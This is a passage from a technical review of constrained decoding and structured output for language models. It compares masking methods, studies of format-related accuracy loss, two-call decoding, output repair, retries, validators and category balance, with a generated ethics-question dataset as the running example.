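With all three kinds of information, SHIM cut the divergence to less than a quarter of masking's and ran at a similar speed. The logistic regression, a much simpler model than the neural network, did almost as well and was faster than masking, probably because it avoided choices that led to long, forced endings. It beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars.

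ASAp's poor result is partly due to a limit of 100 samples per grammar, which Özgü and colleagues set because the method was so slow. Park and colleagues had allowed 2,000.

There is little evidence beyond these formulas. On four database queries, the logistic regression came closer to the target than masking on three and did worse on the fourth, the only one that combined two tables. It took 4.78 seconds per output on average, compared with 3.86 for masking and about 80 for ASAp. All of these tests used one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and none involved free text like that in the slots of a question template.

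SHIM would hardly be worth the effort for a dataset of 1,200 ethics questions, because the 1,000 outputs it trains on would nearly fill the dataset. If 84% of those outputs fit the template, the researcher could keep them and generate more. SHIM makes more sense when a developer will use a grammar many thousands of times with a model that often breaks it.

ASAp, AdapTrack and SHIM adjust probabilities at every step, so they suit models that developers run themselves. With a hosted model, a researcher can still measure the distortion by generating a few hundred questions with the constraint and a few hundred without it, discarding the invalid ones from the unconstrained set, and comparing the actions and circumstances in the two sets.

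## Whether a required format lowers accuracy

Researchers broadly agree that asking for a fixed format can lower the accuracy of small open-weight models on multi-step reasoning problems. They disagree about the cause, which determines the remedy. If masking is the cause, a developer could correct the mask, as ASAp and SHIM do, or drop it and retry the replies that fail. If the request for a format is the cause, the model needs to work out its answer before formatting it, which usually takes extra tokens or a second call.

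### The 2024 finding and the objection to it

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared prose answers with formatted ones from five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K arithmetic, a puzzle about shuffled objects, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. On these tasks, accuracy was usually highest in prose and lowest in JSON mode. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat prose. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was more accurate in JSON mode at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses.

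Part of the accuracy loss came from the order of the fields. On Last Letter, every JSON reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to improve the answer.

Unreadable output probably caused another part of the drop. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% in plain text and 87% when told only to reply in JSON, but 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. About 60% of its JSON replies on that benchmark failed to parse, so most of the missing answers may have been right.

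Kurt, who works for .txt, the maker of the dotjson engine, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not equivalent. One JSON prompt for Last Letter told Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the record and a worked example, then ran it with and without constrained decoding. Accuracy was 77% with the constraint and 73% without. On all three reasoning tasks, constrained output scored 1 to 4 points higher than prose.

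Those gains are small, since 4 points on a 150-question test is six answers. Kurt's schema also required the answer to be four capital letters, which helps the model with the content of the answer as well as its format. The rerun therefore shows that the original loss depended on the prompt, but it is weak evidence that constraints improve reasoning. Dylan Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) accepts much of Kurt's criticism, though its title repeats the original concern.

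Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a schema that OpenAI enforced. Compared with prose, its score fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K and rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on Last Letter. These gaps are much smaller than the ones that started the dispute.

### Separating the request from the mask

*The Format Tax*, published in April 2026, separates the two possible causes. The researchers gave ten models the same problems with no format mentioned, with a format requested in the prompt, and with both the request and constrained decoding. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The table shows each model's accuracy in prose and the average change in percentage points, with thinking turned off.

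| Model | Accuracy in prose | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
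| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open-weight models (the first six rows), the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. When the researchers tested each combination of open-weight model, task and format separately, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it without masking. Most of the loss remained when the prompt described the schema and included examples.

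Masking had a larger effect in some cases than on average. On the mathematics problems in JSON, requesting the format lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about 6.6 points, and masking lowered it by another 4.3.

Masking raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not raise accuracy, which was 57.3% without masking and 55.7% with it. The researchers counted correct answers even when the format was wrong. A pipeline that accepts only valid output would benefit far more from masking. If validity and correctness were unrelated, about 32% of replies would be both correct and valid without masking, and about 51% with it.

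Requesting a format may lower accuracy by shortening the model's working. Formatted replies were shorter than prose replies in 71% of comparisons, typically by about 160 tokens. Right answers most often became wrong where the length changed most, in either direction. Some answers changed by chance because the models ran at temperature 1, but chance alone wouldn't explain the link with length.

Three newer closed models, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost almost no accuracy when asked to use a required format, so a format need not lower accuracy. Their training is private, so it is unknown why they lost so little.

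GPT-5.4 nano nevertheless became much less accurate when the engine enforced a format other than JSON. On the mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 59.4 points under the XML grammar and 28.7 under the LaTeX one, but rose by 2.2 under JSON. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. With one XML prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to work under JSON constraints and that the skill did not carry over to other formats.

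The same could happen with the ethics dataset, because the pattern for its template is not JSON either. A pattern can't detect empty phrases in the slots, so the researcher should read a sample.

### A proof that masking does no harm, and its conditions

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, published in October, argue that masking cannot lower accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and is about to write its answer. At each step *t* on the way to the correct answer, let *Z*ₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the mask allows. Masking divides by *Z*ₜ at each step, so over an answer of *T* tokens:

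```
P_masked(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)
```

No *Z* can exceed 1, so masking never lowers this probability. For example, a model might give the right label 60% of the time and begin with a code fence 20% of the time. Blocking the fence leaves 80% of the probability, which raises the right label's share to 60/80, or 75%. At temperature 0, if the model's unmasked reply is right and valid, the mask blocks none of its tokens, so the masked reply is the same.

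The proof depends on some conditions:

- The format has to permit the correct answer. If the schema demands a whole number and the answer is 2.5, masking lowers its probability to zero.
- The reasoning has to be the same with and without the mask. If the model reasons inside a JSON field, the mask can change the reasoning as well as the answer.
- A right answer in the wrong format has to count as wrong. By this rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when it reasoned in JSON without masking and 86.7% with it, largely because the scoring rejected code fences that a lenient parser could have removed.

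The proof also doesn't show that masking beats retrying until a reply is valid. Retrying divides the correct answer's probability by the model's overall chance of a valid reply, and that chance may be smaller or larger than the product of the *Z*s. In the earlier example of five-digit strings, if the correct answer were 10000, masking would leave its probability at 1/32 and retrying would raise it to 1/17. If the correct answer were 00000, masking would do far better than retrying.

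The experiments covered ten open-weight models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters that solved problems, and an eleventh that extracted answers in a second call. With matched prompts, constrained decoding was at least as accurate as unconstrained decoding. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from requiring the answer to have exactly four letters. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter when it reasoned in prose and then wrote a JSON answer. Enforcing the JSON did not change the score, but requiring four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case from the paper, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the four-letter rule produced "oyaa".

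A rule that limits what the answer can be, such as the list of four permitted categories in the ethics dataset, is therefore often more useful than a rule about braces and quotation marks.

### Why other studies blame the mask

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison on 500 problems from MATH. In the table below, the first two columns and the last come from that comparison. The third column shows how often replies were both correct and valid in the paper's main results, which used a similar prompt without masking.

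| Model | Right, no format requested | Right, JSON requested | Right and valid, JSON requested | Right, JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Masking lowered these models' accuracy by 9 to 28 points (second column against the last), far more than the request did. Without masking, however, many right answers were in a form that a program would reject, and masking hardly changed the share that was both right and valid (third column). Masking probably lowered accuracy because it stopped the models from breaking the format to reason in prose.

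Masking can lower the share of replies that are right in any form without lowering the share that are both right and valid, which are the ones a strict pipeline can use. This would reconcile much of the evidence, but the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On GSM8K, the 14B model's share of right and valid replies fell from 91.1% to 86.4% when masking replaced prompting.

Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, also attributes the loss of accuracy to the decoder instead of the request. Differences between schemas may explain part of the disagreement. Reddy and colleagues' schema required a list of steps before the answer, while *The Format Tax* used a single free-text field for reasoning, which may have interfered less.

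Accuracy falls most clearly when a schema leaves no room for reasoning. In the main test in *The Constraint Tax*, three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters had to return only an answer. Masking raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and cut accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%, though the share of replies that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. In a smaller test with four models, accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with an added field for reasoning, and 40.7% when the models solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards.

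### Answering first and formatting afterwards

Whatever the cause, these studies generally found that small models did better when they worked out the answer before formatting it. The most direct method is to ask the question without mentioning a format, then have a model put the answer into the required form in a second call. When Tam and colleagues tried this in 2024, most models were nearly as accurate as when they answered in prose.

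In *The Format Tax*, the second call significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. The reformatted answers were also more accurate than the original prose answers in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the second call sometimes did more than reformat.

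Letting the model think before a single formatted reply gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but lowered accuracy in 11 combinations, with most of the harm on the logic puzzles. With thinking turned on, a second call added about 8 points on the science questions and 9 on the logic puzzles, averaged over the six open-weight models, but almost nothing on the mathematics problems.

Draft-conditioned decoding, the method that Reddy and colleagues propose, is a two-call method with masking in the second call. It works as follows:

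1. The model writes an unconstrained draft of its reasoning and answer.
2. The software adds the draft to the original prompt.
3. The model, or a smaller one, writes the final output under a mask.

Their example asks the model to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 for *x* and return a JSON record with only an answer field. Under ordinary masking, the model answered 27, the intermediate value of 2*x* − 1. With the draft in its prompt, it gave the correct answer, 14, with a probability close to 1.

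Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to the higher probability that the model gives to allowed tokens after a draft. Without a draft, the model tends to begin with a word such as "Ok", so the mask has to force an unlikely opening brace. They measure the distortion as log(1/α), where α is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If α is 1%, the distortion is 4.6, and if a draft raises α to 90%, it falls to 0.1. But the draft is also the model's only chance to work through the problem, so the example can't show how much of the gain comes from that and how much from the smaller distortion.

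Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, draft-conditioned decoding raised the average share of answers that were both correct and valid from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, the smallest model went from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest from 86.4% to 95.2%. Formatting the draft can take little compute, since a 7B model that wrote drafts for a 1.5B model to format did better on GSM8K than a 14B model under masking alone.

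*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper from Nguyen and colleagues' group, describes a method that avoids the second call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the engine then switches the mask on. In the group's October tests, the trigger was the token that ends a reply, so when the model was about to stop, the engine made it write a JSON record containing its answer instead. This added fewer than 15 tokens per reply, while the two-call method nearly doubled token use.

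The table compares the methods in those tests, with format and answer rules enforced in every case.

| Model | GSM8K: reasoning in JSON | GSM8K: two calls | GSM8K: switch in one call | Last Letter: reasoning in JSON | Last Letter: two calls | Last Letter: switch in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 2.0% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 43.8% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
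| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.9% | 88.9% | 91.6% | 92.8% |

Switching within one call did about as well as using two calls, or better, and reasoning in JSON lowered the newer Qwen models' accuracy only slightly. Llama 3 8B scored 2.0%, but Kurt got 77% from the same model on the same kind of puzzle, also with reasoning inside JSON and masking. Kurt's prompt included a worked example, while the prompts in these tests did not. A developer whose model does badly in JSON should therefore try a better prompt before adding a second call.

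### Extraction, labelling and question writing

A required format should lower accuracy less on tasks that need little reasoning, because there is less reasoning for it to cut short. Nguyen and colleagues had four Qwen models label film reviews as positive or negative. Limiting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Allowing only substitutes, such as "Good" or "Disappointing", while the prompt still asked for the original labels lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The names that a schema permits should therefore match the names in the prompt.

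The choice of format can greatly affect extraction accuracy. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) had 13 open-weight models extract names and other details from text and return them in JSON, XML or an inline notation. Changing the format moved F1 scores by 2 to 46 points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its items that are correct. Some of the spread may come from replies that the parser couldn't read. Lepagnol and colleagues recommend trying each format on a small sample, because the best one depends on the model and the dataset.

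One result from *The Constraint Tax* seems to show a large loss of accuracy on a very easy task. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar records. All the records fitted the schema with or without masking, but 91.5% were right without masking and only 48.0% with it. Every error under masking included a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Exact masking alone can't explain this fall, because the proof above shows that, with the same prompt, it never makes a correct and valid record less likely. Something else probably differed, perhaps the prompt or an engine that blocked valid tokens, as Picard found some engines do. The schema check would have missed the fall, so a developer should compare the records' contents before and after turning constraints on.

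Nobody seems to have measured how a required format affects short templated questions. The nearest evidence is a writing test in *The Format Tax*, in which five models wrote longer pieces and another model judged them. Asking for LaTeX lowered the quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100, and removing the markup before judging made little difference. Having the models write first and format in a second call reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 7 points. LaTeX documents are much harder to produce than a JSON list of one-sentence questions, so the loss for the ethics dataset is probably smaller.

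The hard part of writing the ethics questions is thinking of varied situations that fit the category, and a strict format could make the model worse at this. To test this, the researcher could generate 100 privacy questions as a plain list and 100 in the required format, put the plain ones into the template by hand, and have someone rate the mixed set without knowing which is which.

If the formatted questions are worse, one remedy is to make a second call for each of the 60 requests. A cheaper one is to add a field called `situation` before `question`, in which the model describes the case in its own words, and have the program discard that field afterward. At 30 tokens per question, this would add about 36,000 output tokens to the whole dataset. The field has to come first because a description written after the question could not improve it.

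## Parsing, repair, retries and filtering

Better prompts, masks and second calls reduce format deviations, but some outputs still fail. The program that receives them usually handles these failures in five steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | The model's text | Data, or a syntax error | The parser reads the wrong part of the text |
| Repair | Text or data with a fault | A corrected version | The correction changes the content |
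| Validate | Data | Accepted records and a list of faults | Nonsense that obeys the rules passes |
| Retry | The failed request, sometimes with the error | A new reply | The model repeats the fault |
| Discard | Records that still fail | A smaller dataset | Some kinds of record disappear more than others |

### Parsing and repair

A lenient parser has to find the data in a reply before reading it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had models answer survey questions. Its parser removes code fences and takes the first block in curly braces, which can go wrong when a reply contains several blocks. If the ethics prompt includes an example record and the model copies it before writing its own, a parser like this collects the example and misses the new question.

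*PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) measured how much lenient parsing recovers. Six open-weight models extracted six details, such as the lens and shutter speed, from 37,346 descriptions of photographs. Kotte scored the same replies twice, once with a parser that accepted only valid JSON with exactly the right fields, and once after a program had cleaned them up. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

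| Model | Strict | Lenient | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.421 | 0.588 | 0.167 |
| StableLM | 0.168 | 0.312 | 0.144 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.522 | 0.656 | 0.134 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.116 | 0.246 | 0.130 |
| Phi-3 | 0.284 | 0.398 | 0.114 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.685 | 0.745 | 0.060 |

Every model improved, but the gap between the best and worst models shrank only from 0.569 to 0.499. Most of the difference between them therefore came from the content of their answers.

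PromptPort's clean-up has five steps:

1. Remove code fences and other wrappers.
2. Find the most plausible JSON in the remaining text.
3. Fix common syntax errors, such as trailing commas and single quotation marks.
4. Match field names regardless of capitals, and standardise values such as "f/2.8" and "f2.8".
5. Add any missing field with the value null.

Removing a code fence doesn't change a record's content, but filling a missing field with null can. In this dataset, null means that the description does not mention the detail. If a model leaves out the lens field and the repair fills it with null, the record indicates that the description mentions no lens, even if it does, and the omission no longer shows up as a missing field.

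PromptPort then tries to improve the content. A small trained classifier estimates the probability that each value is correct. The program starts from the best single model's answers, replaces a value when another model's looks much more likely to be right, and returns null when none looks reliable. This raised the score from 0.745 to 0.890, close to the 0.896 that a perfect choice among the six models' answers would reach. The method needs a reply from each model. It replaced 23.4% of all values, and 12.8% of those replacements were wrong, so about 3% of the values in its output were wrong replacements that no schema check would catch.

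Other common repairs involve guesses too. *Plausible but Not Valid* clips numbers outside the permitted range, so on a five-point scale a 7 becomes a 5, which looks like a genuine strong opinion. *GutenOCR* (2026), a system for reading documents, treats any field whose name contains "text" or "label" as the text field. In the ethics dataset, the same rule could mistake a category stored under "label" for the question. A tool that closes open quotation marks would turn the cut-off record "Is it acceptable to read a di" into valid JSON, so the program has to check the template after the repair as well as before.

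Some pipelines use a model to make the repair. The prompt in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tells the model to fix only the JSON and to preserve the question and answers character for character. A program can check this by comparing the letters and digits before and after the repair. The repair prompt in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) lets the model skip items that look like gibberish, so a repaired list could be shorter than the original.

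*Springdrift* (2026) argues against all repair rules, because they accumulate as special cases and hide gradual changes in a model's output. Its software instead checks output against a strict schema and retries when the check fails. A compromise is to allow only repairs with one possible result, and to count them. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of models playing games, one repair rule recovered a move from broken JSON only if the reply contained a single complete move field. The rule applied to 24 of 5,000 decisions, too few to affect the results much.

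### Three kinds of validator

A validator can be a set of rules, a trained classifier or another language model used as a judge.

| Validator | What it can check | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The template's fixed words, the length and the number of questions | A pattern and a few lines of code | Nonsense that fits the pattern |
| Trained classifier | Whether a question belongs in its category | Many labelled examples | Faults unlike those in its training data |
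| Model as judge | The category, and whether the question makes sense | A prompt and extra calls | Whatever the judge misunderstands |

Rules are the best choice for checking the template itself, because they give the same result every time and use almost no compute. They can also be more accurate than people. Amit Verma, whose tests of nine models supplied many of the failure counts in earlier sections, labelled 100 failures by hand without seeing the program's labels. Verma gave the same label to only 12 of the 30 that the program had classed as length violations. The labelling screen shortened long outputs, but even with the full text, few people could reliably tell that a 260-character text exceeds a 250-character limit.

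A trained classifier suits large projects. Kotte trained PromptPort's classifier on 248,964 labelled examples in about two hours on one graphics processor. The final score was 0.890 when the classifier saw the photograph's description as well as the extracted values, and 0.695 when it saw only the values. A classifier for the ethics dataset would also need to see both the question and its intended category, and labelling enough examples would take longer than reading all 1,200 questions.

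Dataset builders often use a judge model to check meaning because it needs no training data. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, generated 31,777 question-answer pairs about German law. A reviewing model checked that each question was answerable from the statute, that the statute supported the answer, and that the pair did not duplicate another. It discarded 7,872 pairs, about a quarter.

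Judges also reject good records. Suppose 3% of the 1,200 ethics questions are in the wrong category, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the others. It would remove about 32 bad questions and 58 good ones, so nearly two-thirds of the rejected questions would be correctly categorized. A person should read a sample of the rejects before the program discards them.

Checking each criterion separately shows which instruction needs work, whereas a single overall verdict hides it. *JointCQ* (2025), which generates factual claims and search queries, uses a judge at temperature 0 to check items this way. Only 61.8% of items passed the test of making sense without their original context, while more than 90% passed each of the other tests.

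A record can pass a check and still be wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), models wrote programs to calculate European statistics. Even in the best condition, 18 of the 87 programs that ran without an error gave the wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of retries

If each attempt passes with probability *r*, and attempts are independent, the program needs attempt *k* only when the previous *k* − 1 have all failed. That happens with probability (1 − *r*)^(*k* − 1). Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of attempts:

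```
1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r
```

After *m* attempts, a share (1 − *r*)^*m* of the records is still missing. The table's last column covers a first attempt and three retries.

| Pass rate | Expected attempts without a limit | Missing after 1 attempt | Missing after 2 | Missing after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 1% | 0.01% | Almost none |
| 90% | 1.11 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 84% | 1.19 | 16% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
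| 50% | 2 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 22% | 4.5 | 78% | 61% | 37% |

The 84% row matches the earlier estimate for the short ethics template when the program checks each question separately. After four attempts, about one of the 1,200 questions would still be missing. The 22% row matches the longer template when the program rejects a whole batch of 20 for one bad question. After four attempts, about 22 of the 60 batches would still be missing.

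The formula overestimates how well retries work when some requests are harder than others. If 90% of requests always pass and 10% never do, the average pass rate is 90%, but 10% of the records stay missing however often the program retries. Amit Verma's results show a milder version of this. If the attempts had been independent, about 10 of the 2,896 steps would still have failed after three retries, but 25 did. In 24 of those, Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeded a length limit.

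The program can also retry only the items that failed. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) generated groups of number rules and asked the model to replace only the faulty rules in a group. About a third of the groups needed at least one revision. Similarly, if 18 of 20 ethics questions pass, the program can keep them and request two more.

### Sending the error back

A blind retry sends the same prompt again, while an informed retry adds the error message and often the failed output. The added text changes the model's output probabilities, which can make the retry more or less likely to succeed.

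Returning the error to the model probably helped with Haiku's code fences, because a blind retry at temperature 0 would almost certainly have repeated them. After Amit Verma's program did this, 240 of the 475 second attempts were valid, and no third attempt had a fence. The study had no blind retries for comparison.

About a third of the error messages were incomplete, however, because a fence hid another fault in the record. In 23 of its 24 unresolved cases, Haiku received the message about the length limit only once before its retries ran out. Verma recommends removing the fence first, validating the contents and reporting every fault together, but did not test this.

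For errors in content, blind retries have often done as well or better. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), Yuvraj Verma gave small coding models up to eight retries on 378 programming tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end.

| Model | Blind retry | Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | Failed program and test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
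| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The models tended to copy their failed programs when these were in the context. Between 33% and 68% of those retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of retries without the failed program in the context. Including failed attempts did less harm with stronger models, whose attempts were presumably closer to correct.

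Studies of other tasks suggest the same. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a Qwen model writing formal proofs recovered 46 times when told only that it had failed, and 23 times when shown its failed proof instead. In the study of European statistics, retries with error messages led to a correct answer in 14 of 20 cases, and blind retries in 10 of 15. *Failing to Explore* (2026), which tested models on search tasks, allowed up to 20 blind retries before sending an error message, because models often repeated an invalid move after seeing it.

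Feedback may still help when it tells the model something new. In *FMC* (2025), models translated mathematics problems into a formal language. Showing them the checker's syntax error messages barely helped, as 4 second attempts passed with the messages and 3 without. Explaining how the translation differed in meaning from the problem raised overall accuracy by 10.52%.

When a model rewords an ethics question, it is reasonable to resend the same prompt once or twice, then add a sentence restating the template. It is best to leave the failed question out of the new prompt, because the model might copy its wording.

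### Retries at low temperature

At temperature 0, a blind retry may repeat the fault exactly. Yuvraj Verma found that the coding models returned identical programs each time and therefore ran all retries at temperature 0.8. Hosted models are less predictable. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), their output at temperature 0 can change with the hardware and with how many requests the server processes together. These changes won't reliably fix a fault.

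A slightly higher temperature helps only a little. Suppose after an action the model gives "if" a probability of 60% and "when" 40%, with nothing else likely. Lowering the temperature to *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. At temperature 0.2, "when" falls to 12%, so three retries would produce it at least once only 31% of the time, compared with 78% at temperature 1.

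Some programs therefore raise the temperature with each retry. *From Token to Action* (2025) starts at 0 and adds 0.1 whenever a reply is empty or contains malformed JSON. A higher temperature won't prevent something the model does almost every time, such as Haiku's code fences, so the prompt or the parser has to change instead.

### Discarding what still fails

Most published pipelines limit retries and then drop the record. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, generated pairs of contrasting replies to train a method of controlling models. They retried malformed JSON up to three times and then excluded the example. The generator in *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (Koc, 2025) allows three attempts at each set of trivia questions. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) allows five rounds, and its reference answers needed 2.3 rounds on average.

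Records that still fail after retries often differ from those that failed at first. *ToolLoop* (2026), which generates examples of models using software tools, kept 11,024 examples and discarded 280 after three retries. Most of the 280 had persistent contradictions in their content, which further format repair would not have fixed.

The alternative is to generate a surplus and filter it. At a pass rate of 84%, getting 300 good questions takes 357 attempts on average. Being about 97% sure of reaching 300 takes about 375, or more if failures cluster in certain batches. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a framework for generating datasets, describes generating a surplus and filtering it as the common pattern. It recommends checking the distribution afterward, since a filter can remove more from some categories than from others.

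A program should also save the records it rejects. *CuratorKIT* (2026) writes each one to a file with the reason for its rejection, and counts the records that pass each stage. From this file, the ethics researcher can see whether the missing questions were mostly about honesty, and can recover them if the checking code was at fault.

### Filling the template in code

A program can avoid most of these steps by asking the model only for the slots and adding the fixed words itself, which takes one line of code:

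```
question = "Is it acceptable to " + action + " when " + circumstance + "?"
```

Every question then follows the template, but the slots can still contain faults. In these invented examples, simple rules catch three of the four.

| Slot returned by the model | Assembled question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Action: "to read a diary" | Is it acceptable to to read a diary when… | Remove a leading "to" |
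| Circumstance: "when its owner has died" | …when when its owner has died? | Remove a leading "when" |
| Circumstance: "its owner has died?" | …when its owner has died?? | Remove a final question mark |
| Action: "reading a diary" | Is it acceptable to reading a diary when… | Retry, or have a judge check the grammar |

The researcher could go further and write the actions and circumstances by hand. Twenty of each would give 400 combinations, and the researcher could control exactly how many go into each category, but many combinations would make no sense.

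Code can also write the whole question and have the model make it sound natural. In *RINGSQL*, Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026) used this approach to generate 5,000 questions about databases, each paired with a query in SQL, the standard database language. They wrote 32 templates and generators that work with any database. For each question, the program fills a template with names and values from a database, converts the result to SQL by fixed rules and produces a stiff but accurate question. GPT-4o mini then rewords the question, using a prompt that contains the SQL, a description of the database and three similar examples.

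The researchers compared this with the filled templates alone and with a model that wrote questions from the SQL and the database's structure. An automatic evaluator scored how well each question matched the template version's meaning and how natural it sounded.

| Method | Consistency | Relevance | Naturalness | Questions with a unique grammatical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template filled by code | Reference | Reference | 53.61 | 81.03% |
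| Model alone | 54.45 | 52.30 | 91.75 | 94.25% |
| Template reworded by a model | 75.07 | 74.07 | 89.31 | 92.79% |

Rewording the template questions produced questions that were nearly as natural as the model's own and kept much more of the intended meaning. The comparison somewhat favours rewording, because the template questions served as the reference and only the rewording model had seen them. A question written directly from the SQL could be correct but lose points for different wording. Still, the researchers found that the model working alone got worse as the queries became more complex, while the rewording method held up.

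Rewording would defeat the purpose of the ethics dataset, which needs identical fixed words. It would suit a dataset whose questions should vary but must each keep a known meaning and category. The program could record the category before the model sees the question, so that rewording couldn't alter the recorded label, though the reworded question might no longer fit it.

Template filling also concentrates the risk, because a mistake in a template recurs in every item built from it. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems generated by code, tests each of its 150 templates with 500 random settings to confirm that the calculations and the format are right. Model judges and human experts then review the templates, with deliberate errors mixed in to test the experts, who caught all of them. The researcher could run a similar but much smaller check on the ethics dataset by assembling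 20 questions in each category and reading them before generating the rest.

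## How deviations change the category balance of a generated dataset

Category balance is how closely a dataset's category shares match the intended ones. For the ethics dataset, the target is a quarter each for honesty, privacy, property and safety. The finished dataset can miss that target if the model writes the categories in the wrong proportions, or if the program discards more questions from some categories than from others.

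### Asking the model for the right shares

The ethics program requests one category at a time, so the model never decides how many privacy questions to write. In many other generated datasets, the model makes such choices. For example, it often decides which letter is correct in a multiple-choice question. The correct answer should appear at A, B, C and D about equally often, because otherwise someone who always picks the most common letter can score well without knowing the subject.

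In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) had six models write 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, one per call. They instructed the models to place the correct answer at random, with equal chances for each letter. All six departed from an even split by far more than chance would explain. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D.

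Each of the same models also wrote 1,000 short descriptions of a person wearing a coat, as prompts for an image generator. Each request to the models stated the target shares for gender, ethnicity and coat colour. The table shows some results for three of the models.

| Attribute | Share requested | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 50.5% | 25.0% | 97.2% | 78.7% |
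| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0% | 42.9% | 10.3% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 4.7% | 29.1% |
| Green coat | 14.3% | 54% | 55% | 29% |
| Red coat | 14.3% | 28% | 1% | 54% |

The errors run in different directions for different models, so a correction worked out for one model may make another worse.

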